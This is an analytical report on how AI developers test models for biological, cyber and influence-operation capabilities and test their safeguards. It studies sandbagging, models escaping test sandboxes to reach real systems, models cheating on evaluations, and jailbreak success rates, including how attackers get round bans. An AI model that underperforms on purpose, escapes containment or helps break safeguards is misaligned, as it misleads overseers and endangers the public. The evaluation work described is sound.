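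Even a routine update to the software that runs a test can change which model scores higher. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of image-based questions about laboratory virology. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and similar gaps in other system cards are weak evidence of a difference in capability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends prompting models consistently, varying the wording over several runs, checking whether test questions leaked into the training data, and finding out whether a low score reflects refusal or deliberate underperformance.

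Interpreting a score also requires a human comparison. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test, more than twice the expert average of 0.221. For the RNA task, the comparison group is 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, who had two to three hours each. The extended condition has no fair human comparison because nobody gave those people eight graded reports to learn from.

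Finally, the developer should set score thresholds before it sees the results, because afterwards it can always choose a threshold above its model's score. Ideally it sets two. It treats the capability as absent if the model scores below the lower threshold and as present if the model scores above the higher one. If the score falls in between, more testing is needed.

### The attempt budget

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ, or about 18% for ten attempts, 51% for 35 and 87% for 100. Two testers could therefore report success rates of 2% and 87% for the same model if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed a hundred and counted any success.

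Both reports would be accurate, and the right one to use depends on how easily the attacker can check whether an attempt works. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often test an attack on a copy and see the result at once, so a hundred attempts may take little effort. In biology, checking a single answer can take weeks of lab work, and a novice with a hundred different protocols may not know which one is right.

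The assumption that attempts are independent is also a strong one. A 2% average success rate could mean that the model solves each task occasionally, or that it always solves two tasks in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case extra attempts add nothing. Evaluators need success rates for each task to distinguish these cases.

The number of attempts limits what a test can detect. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at the RNA task, which is reasonable for estimating an average score but would be a poor way to look for a rare success. A model with a 2% success rate would fail all eight attempts about 85% of the time.

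### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | Cost | What a strong result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | Low, and quick to repeat | The model has the knowledge | Experts write the questions, and a novice may not know what to ask |
| Agent task | Moderate, and needs a sealed environment | The model can carry out a long piece of work | Goals and scoring are clearer than in real projects |
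| Expert red-teaming | High, and uses scarce specialists | The model helps across a whole plan | There are few raters, who may disagree |
| Uplift trial | Highest, especially in a laboratory | People do better with the model | It may be too small, and newer models may appear before it ends |

In an agent task, the model works by itself with tools for hours or longer. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Tasks like this can go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic did not run its older automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them.

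Cybersecurity agent tasks can also be dangerous to run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier, several models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Tests that are hard enough to measure hacking ability now need environments that can contain a highly capable model.

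In expert red-teaming, specialists work through a harmful scenario with the model and rate how much it helped. They can follow a plan through many steps and notice mistakes that an automatic grader would miss. They cannot easily judge how well a less expert person would have done. Researchers try to measure that with uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't.

### What happened in a real laboratory

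Hong and colleagues ran the largest published trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received no technical instruction, so they had to work out the methods and choose the right materials themselves.

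The five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

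That interval is so wide that the data are compatible with AI cutting the 6.6% success rate to about a quarter of that, or raising it to about 17%. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a doubled success rate from such a low base would take around 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

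The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

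The weak effect was partly due to the limits of 2025 models and how participants used them. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Better models or more practised users might overcome these problems. But manual skill is harder to convey in text, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

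The trial by Hong and colleagues gives later testers a design and a human baseline, but its result is a poor estimate of what a late-2026 model would do. They warn against treating that result as a worst case, partly because better tools and users more familiar with the models could change it. The trial is still a reason to doubt that high benchmark scores translate into real-world help, since the models it used were already outperforming experts on some biology tests. Measuring partial progress could make future trials much more informative, because a task that hardly anyone completes reveals little about either group.

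### Why Mythos 5.1 counted as CB-1 and not CB-2

Anthropic has two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It also set the levels of performance that would count as "notable capability" in its automated tests of Mythos 5.1.

| Threshold | What the test measures | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Planning the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
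| CB-1 | Answering image-based virology questions | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| CB-1 | Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening and still works | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | All five for one pathogen |
| CB-2 | Predicting and designing RNA function from limited data | 75th percentile of human participants; then the top participant | Above the 75th percentile |
| CB-2 | Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble, by reasoning alone | Better than a basic use of a specialised protein model | Better |

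The first two rows suggest that the model might be able to help with known weapons, though 0.81 is only just above the threshold. The failure on DNA screening is weak evidence because Anthropic itself doubted the grading. Anthropic admitted it could not say with full confidence whether the model had CB-1 capabilities. But it had already treated weaker models as having them and had the corresponding safeguards running, so it could treat Mythos 5.1 the same way without proof. This is a sensible way to handle ambiguous evidence, but it means the CB-1 label does not show that novices succeed more often with the model.

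Whether the model had reached CB-2 was harder to decide. In the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th-percentile human score for prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. The company concluded that the model matched top performers in the US labour market on this kind of work. Based on the scores alone, it would have had good reason to worry that the model had reached CB-2.

Anthropic calls these tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators because designing sequences is only one part of developing a weapon. To meet the threshold, a model must be able to replace a scarce specialist, which takes more than sequence design, so the company turned to exercises in which people used the model on larger problems.

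Experts in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score closest to what the CB-2 threshold describes.

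They also found mistakes that could ruin a long project. The model made scaling errors by factors of ten, gave figures for yield and dose that turned out to be guesses, and reassured users about practical obstacles until challenged. It returned to the same design however people prompted it, and occasionally misrepresented the findings of real papers. Users who already knew the subject could catch these errors, but others tended to carry them forward. This is probably the best argument for Anthropic's verdict, because a team that needs the model in place of a specialist is less able to notice its mistakes.

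A defensive exercise by the Frontier Design Group gave a less reassuring result. The group paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. With five teams and no group working without AI, the exercise proves little about the size of the effect, but it is some evidence that the model can narrow the gap between a capable generalist and a specialist.

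Anthropic concluded that the weaknesses its experts had found kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This conclusion is plausible, but it isn't based on a score that Anthropic set in advance. The model passed the main thresholds for novel weapons, and the conclusion then came from ratings and comments by a fairly small number of people. They generally worked with the helpful-only snapshot, whose flaws may have been worse than the released model's. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence, and it kept the wider biological safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2, after finding that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the same weaknesses.

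### OpenAI's tests for its GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of biology tests for its High threshold, another for Critical, and additional tests for information. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, names eight biology tests. Four cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and knowledge of biological risks. The others mostly concern how proteins, viruses or microbes will behave, which seems closer to developing something new. One of them, on whether virus shells will assemble, closely resembles a test that Anthropic uses for CB-2.

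OpenAI is also trying to measure the kind of scientific judgement that Anthropic assessed mainly through expert opinion. Turner (2026) picks out three such tests in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test the model's estimates of how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench requires the model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and grades each method's novelty separately from its accuracy. A third test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms.

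Using unpublished results is a good safeguard against a model remembering the answers. But with only 21, the standard error on the model's accuracy would be about 11 percentage points if it were right about half the time. OpenAI calls these tests exploratory, which seems right. SecureBio also ran its own biology benchmarks and found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable. The changes from earlier models were mixed, with no distinct jump.

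The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. OpenAI's announcement of the earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. A perfect score shows only that the test is too easy to measure the model's full ability. Expert-led testing was more informative. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them.

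Testers can confirm that an exploit for real software works by running it, so they don't need a proxy task. Biologists cannot safely do the equivalent, so OpenAI could base its cyber verdict on stronger evidence than either company has for novel biological weapons. A reviewer should still ask how much the experts steered the model, because the Critical threshold depends partly on the model working unguided.

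### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, compared what eight developers disclosed about safety tests of models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each named their tests for biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and included scores from people or other models for comparison.

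The other developers disclosed less. xAI named its biology benchmarks and gave scores, but the institute lists no human baselines for them. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, but did not describe its methods. The institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests in any of the three areas for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. A developer may run tests that it never publishes. The comparison also records whether a developer described its methods, which does not establish that the tests were good.

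The institute noted whether developers ran their final tests on the version they released. This check is useful because a model can change late in training, but it conflicts with testing a helpful-only version. Ideally, a developer should test both versions and explain any difference in the results.

Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 is detailed by these standards. It gives the scores, the number of attempts, the time and token budgets, the scale the experts used and several reasons to doubt the results. It discloses much less about automated research, where Anthropic gives no specific examples of the model's failures and withholds many of its measures of research speed. Among the outside testers, METR disclosed that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 tests, and SecureBio published a full technical report with its methods and their limitations.

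A reader of a system card can quickly check whether the developer says which version of the model it tested, what tools and time the model had, how many attempts it made, and whether refusals counted as failures. The card should also describe the people in the human baseline, give a margin of error, and state when the developer chose the threshold score and what it had promised to do if the model reached it. That promise seems the easiest item to leave out. The Mythos 5.1 card, for example, calls a score above a threshold "notable" but attaches no particular action to it.

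## What capability results cannot settle

### A failed test does not set an upper bound

Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing one may only mean that the testers used poor instructions or the wrong tools. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) made this asymmetry central to their case against relying on evaluations as the main way to keep AI safe.

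They cite a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of them. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% given several.

Repeating a test does not show how the model would perform with different prompts or tools. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate with the prompts and tools used is below about 3%. A thousand more runs of the first buffer-overflow test would have produced a very precise estimate of about 5%, but only for that test's original setup.

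Barnett and Thiergart saw no principled way to tell whether testers had found the full extent of a model's abilities. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might also learn the missing skills from material it sees while working. Testers also look only for dangers they have thought of. A language model also trained on genetic data, for instance, might notice a biological threat that no expert had considered.

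The problem is less severe for misuse, because testers only have to find more of a model's abilities than an attacker could. They have some advantages, such as access to helpful-only models and the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further) on the dangerous task. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights, and a state may have more expertise than the testers. A model's failure on a test is therefore fairly good evidence about what an amateur with an ordinary account could do with it, but much weaker evidence about what a foreign intelligence service could do. Barnett and Thiergart thought the problem much worse for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

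Developers respond by trying harder to elicit the model's best performance and by leaving a safety margin. Anthropic left such a margin with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *AI and Biological Risk*, a set of forecasts about capability thresholds, describes a biological uplift trial in which people with the model did 2.53 times as well as people without it. Anthropic considered this uplift acceptable but could not rule out that the model needed the protections of the company's third safety level, so it applied them.

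This is a good answer when the developer can afford the safeguards, because the decision no longer depends on a negative result. But the developer still has to decide how large the margin should be. The new scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score fourteenfold, and few developers would leave a margin that wide. Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might depend less on scaffolding, which would narrow the gap between a quick test and a thorough one. The gap has not closed, since Mythos 5.1 still did better on every measure of the RNA task when Anthropic gave it more time and some graded examples.

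### When every model passes

A test can also be too easy. Anthropic assesses whether its models could run covert influence campaigns under the compliance framework it maintains for regulators. A Tier 1 model must be able to automate more than half of the infrastructure for a campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model must be able to run the whole campaign with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships with its targets, exploit their trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

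The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 saturated the test, meaning it scored so well that the test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that the model could handle the operational side of a campaign. But nobody had established how well it would work on real people, so Anthropic did not believe the model had "conclusively surpassed" the Tier 2 threshold.

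This inconclusive verdict describes the evidence fairly but is a poor basis for a decision. If only a trial on real people can establish Tier 2, any model that saturates the automated test will get the same verdict, however manipulative it is. Anthropic could run a harmless persuasion trial with volunteers, but it would struggle to justify manipulating people for months without their knowledge. It could also treat the unresolved result as positive, as it did for known biological weapons. The question has some practical importance because, in Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, the share of safe responses on influence operations fell from 79% for Fable 5 to 65% for Fable 5.1.

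Harder tests can help for a while. Mythos 5.1 scored 100% on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests but still fails most of the 869 tasks in another, ExploitGym. The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is unclear, because some of the tasks are impossible. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In August, Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, attributes the lower confidence to the saturation of the company's best task-based tests.

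When capability scores are no longer informative, developers have to rely more on people's judgement, which is also fallible. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey almost uninformative about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

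METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A reviewer of such a judgement should ask how many people the developer consulted, what it asked them, and whether anyone outside the company reached the same view independently.

### The dispute over AI-accelerated research

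METR's review of the February report also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research while people still do much of it. Anthropic's current threshold covers this possibility. A company reaches the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes that AI has doubled the pace at which its models improve or expects this to happen. Anthropic doesn't think its latest model is close to replacing its researchers, so the dispute is about the second condition.

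In the public version of its August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

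In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold". This was a fairly modest claim, since most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR also read the private version of the report and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

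On the same day, METR published a separate estimate of the speed-up, based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's article give several figures that are easy to confuse.

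| Figure | What it measures | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Growth in the index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same growth under other analysis choices, such as how task difficulty is distributed | Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well |
| 1.4 times | The same growth with other developers' models included | Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |
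| 12 times | How much faster staff felt the best internal model made them | It comes from informal polls and concerns people's own work |

The staff could be right about the twelvefold gain even if progress has only doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple calculation. An AI model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and on how efficient the training methods are. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods might have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power is fixed, output rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about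 ten because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. By these rough numbers, a report of researchers working twice as fast would not by itself mean that Anthropic had reached the threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from the public version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not seen the unredacted version. The main problem with this conclusion is that METR used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research, while METR compared it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. But if AI was already helping noticeably during METR's baseline period,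 the true increase would be larger.

It is also hard to say how much of the increase AI caused. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The threshold, though, only requires it to be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so the size of the speed-up seems the harder condition to settle.

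Anthropic changed its position within days. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November for its share offering, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded that this model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic said in a second amendment that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

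The system card and the filing can both be right, since the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. It also makes sense to count expected progress, because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend shows up in benchmark scores. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

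But a threshold based on expectations is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify.

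Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to address. METR's access is a partial remedy because METR could disclose its overall conclusions and where the redactions mattered. Readers still have to trust METR more than METR thought ideal. Better benchmarks alone would not have resolved the disagreement, because the answer depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

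### Abilities change after the test

A developer tests a model with particular tools at a particular time. After GPT-4 Turbo was released, Project Naptime gave it better scaffolding, and its measured ability to exploit buffer overflows jumped with no change to its weights. Barnett and Thiergart note that even on benchmarks without such jumps, scores for the same underlying model often rise steadily as people learn to use it better.

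Fine-tuning can change a model more deeply. A developer that hosts the model on its own computers can control who fine-tunes it, watch how people use it, and withdraw it if a new technique makes it dangerous. A developer can do none of these things once it has released the weights, so before release it needs to test the model after fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, and to allow for techniques that don't exist yet.

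For a hosted model, the obvious remedy is to test again whenever the tools improve substantially. This works well if abilities grow gradually and the developer tests often enough. Developers also hope for some warning from precursors, easier abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. For example, a developer might expect a model to find simple software flaws some time before it can attack a well-defended network. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The harder ability may follow the easier one so quickly that no test falls between them, or both may appear together, perhaps because a single improvement in method produces them. In its August risk report, Anthropic likewise listed sudden change with scale among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

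Testing shortly before public release can also be too late for some risks, because staff may already have been using the model for weeks, including to help build its successor. Brinsa therefore considers the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to a model one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment, since outsiders who watch only public launches miss this earlier use. A developer can still respond to evidence of potential public misuse by withholding the model, but it needs evidence before internal use begins if the danger is that the model might sabotage the company's own work.

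### Deliberate underperformance

Testers might fail to bring out what a model can do, but a model might also hide it by deliberately underperforming on a test, which is called sandbagging. For instance, a model that recognised a hacking test as a test might do badly on purpose, leading its developer to release it with weak safeguards.

Evaluators look for sandbagging partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review this reasoning. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR writes that the review helped it conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. The review also found many cases of the model cheating, which can make a score too high. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

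Developers can also fine-tune a model to do its best on a task. Barnett and Thiergart thought this might work when people can supply good examples, such as known software flaws. It would not work for abilities beyond those of the trainers, who would have no examples of, for instance, a kind of vulnerability that nobody has discovered.

In its system card, Anthropic reported very little sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. It also noted that the model controls what appears in its written reasoning more reliably than earlier models did, which makes that reasoning less useful as a check. In its August risk report, Anthropic considered the danger of diffuse sandbagging, in which a model underperforms slightly across a lot of work, and acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed.

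Finding no sandbagging is a negative result, so it has the same weakness as any failed search for an ability. But Mythos 5.1 did so well on the automated biology tests that it was clearly not hiding most of its knowledge. To mislead Anthropic about novel weapons, it would have had to fake poor scientific judgement in the exercises with experts. That seems unlikely, but it would matter a great deal, because Anthropic's verdict rested mainly on those exercises. If a developer already treats an ability as present, sandbagging on tests for it makes little difference to the release decision.

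### What a positive result leaves open

METR judged that the July models might have crossed a threshold but that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Both can be true, because risk also depends on a model's behaviour and its safeguards.

An example with invented numbers shows how much those other factors can matter. Suppose that ten people a year try to use a model to make a biological weapon, and that its help would raise each person's chance of success by five percentage points. If safeguards stop 90% of them from getting help, the model adds 0.05 successful attempts a year, or one every 20 years on average. If safeguards stop 99%, it adds one every 200 years, which is a tenth of the risk with the same capability result.

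Better capability tests could show whether the increase is closer to four percentage points or six, which would change the estimate by a fifth in either direction, but not whether the safeguards stop 90% of attempts or 99%. Once a model has a dangerous ability, a capability audit can only establish that something else must make deployment safe and indicate how strong that protection needs to be. The developer has to attack the protection to find out whether it works.

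## Testing whether the safeguards hold

When a model crosses a misuse threshold, the developer lists the safeguards meant to keep hostile users from exploiting its capabilities, then asks skilled people to get past them. Anthropic did this for the safeguards it introduced in May 2025. It described the threat and the planned safeguards, reported how they had held up against human attackers and automated tests, and judged whether they were sufficient as a whole.

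| Safeguard | What it does | How a developer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Attack the model with the other layers off |
| Input and output classifiers | Screen requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | Attack the protected model; send harmless requests to count false alarms |
| Vetted access | Limits the less restricted versions to approved users | Have testers apply under false pretences |
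| Account monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns over time, leading to warnings, bans or reports to the police | Measure how soon it catches testers, and how long they need to get a new account |
| Protection of model weights | Stops outsiders and staff from copying the model | Hire security specialists to simulate a theft |

Testing each safeguard layer separately doesn't show how many harmful requests would get past all of them. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of harmful requests. If their errors were unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand would get past all three. If they all missed the same requests, one in ten would. Testers have to attack the complete system to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

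Most of these layers also run on the developer's own computers, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without those layers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that models with freely downloadable weights also largely lack safeguards at the point of use.

Developers cannot rely on greater capability to make a model resistant to attack. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a competition in which more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better than less capable ones. The large improvements came from deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers.

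### Results before and after safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish test results for a model both with and without its safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing them, and tests with safeguards estimate how hard they are to bypass.

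An experiment with chemistry questions shows why a model's knowledge and its refusals both need testing. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o were about equally knowledgeable, with accuracy of 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A capability test alone would have missed that difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 55% and 45% for accuracy, so a refusal test alone would not have shown that someone who got past o1's safeguards would gain more. The researchers had only 39 dangerous questions and no access to unprotected versions of the models, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement of the models.

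If a model is dangerous but reliably refuses harmful requests, Bowen and colleagues think the developer may be able to offer it through its own servers while guarding the weights closely. If a dangerous model refuses poorly, the developer should not deploy it in any form. A harmless model with poor refusals may be safe to release, but the developer has to fix the refusals before building a more capable one.

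One objection is that a single good result can be enough, since a model that cannot help with a weapon is safe whether or not it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that knowing whether the model refuses is still useful for planning.

In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had concentrated on models with few refusals, Google had tested only models with safeguards, and DeepSeek had reported neither kind of result. Practice in 2026 only partly follows the proposal to report both. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives results for influence operations with and without safeguards, but they come from different tests, so nobody can use them to calculate how much of the model's ability the safeguards remove.

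Outside testers have come closer to a direct comparison. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how the model performs when they do, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model. A single overall result would mean little for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share their weights but not all their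 safeguards.

### What a break rate means

For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan runs the same private tests on each new model and reports how often an attack seeking help with chemical or biological weapons breaks the safeguards in a single attempt. The ten-attempt figures in the table below are calculated from Gray Swan's November 2026 results, assuming that attempts are independent.

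| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, ten attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 6.2% | 47% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 3.3% | 29% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 2.9% | 25% |

The ten-attempt figures don't reliably predict how any particular attacker will do. Someone who repeats an approach that the safeguards detect may fail all ten times, while someone who learns from each refusal may do much better than the formula implies and can often reuse an approach once it works.

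Results from Gray Swan's public contests suggest that attackers differ greatly. One set of results covers 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model's safeguards. The average was about 1,260 messages per person, and anyone who sent that many with a constant 2.8% chance of success per message would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people (26%) succeeded, with an average of 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to skill.

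Account bans also lower the chance of a break. If every failed attempt carried a one-in-five chance of a permanent ban, the chance of a break within ten attempts at chemical misuse would fall from 44% to 22% for Gemini 4 Neon, and from 13% to 6% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even unlimited attempts would raise these chances only to 23% and 7%. But a person who could open two more accounts would have about a 55% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards. How well bans work therefore depends heavily on how well the developer checks its customers' identities.

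Developers have more time to detect an attacker who needs many answers. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, describes OpenAI's view that making a biological weapon would probably require repeated requests over weeks or months. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons.

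To notice a pattern over weeks, a developer needs some record of what its customers did. Some business customers pay for a promise that the developer will keep none of their data. Anthropic said in *Previous goals* (2026) that extending this promise to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic has since introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring.

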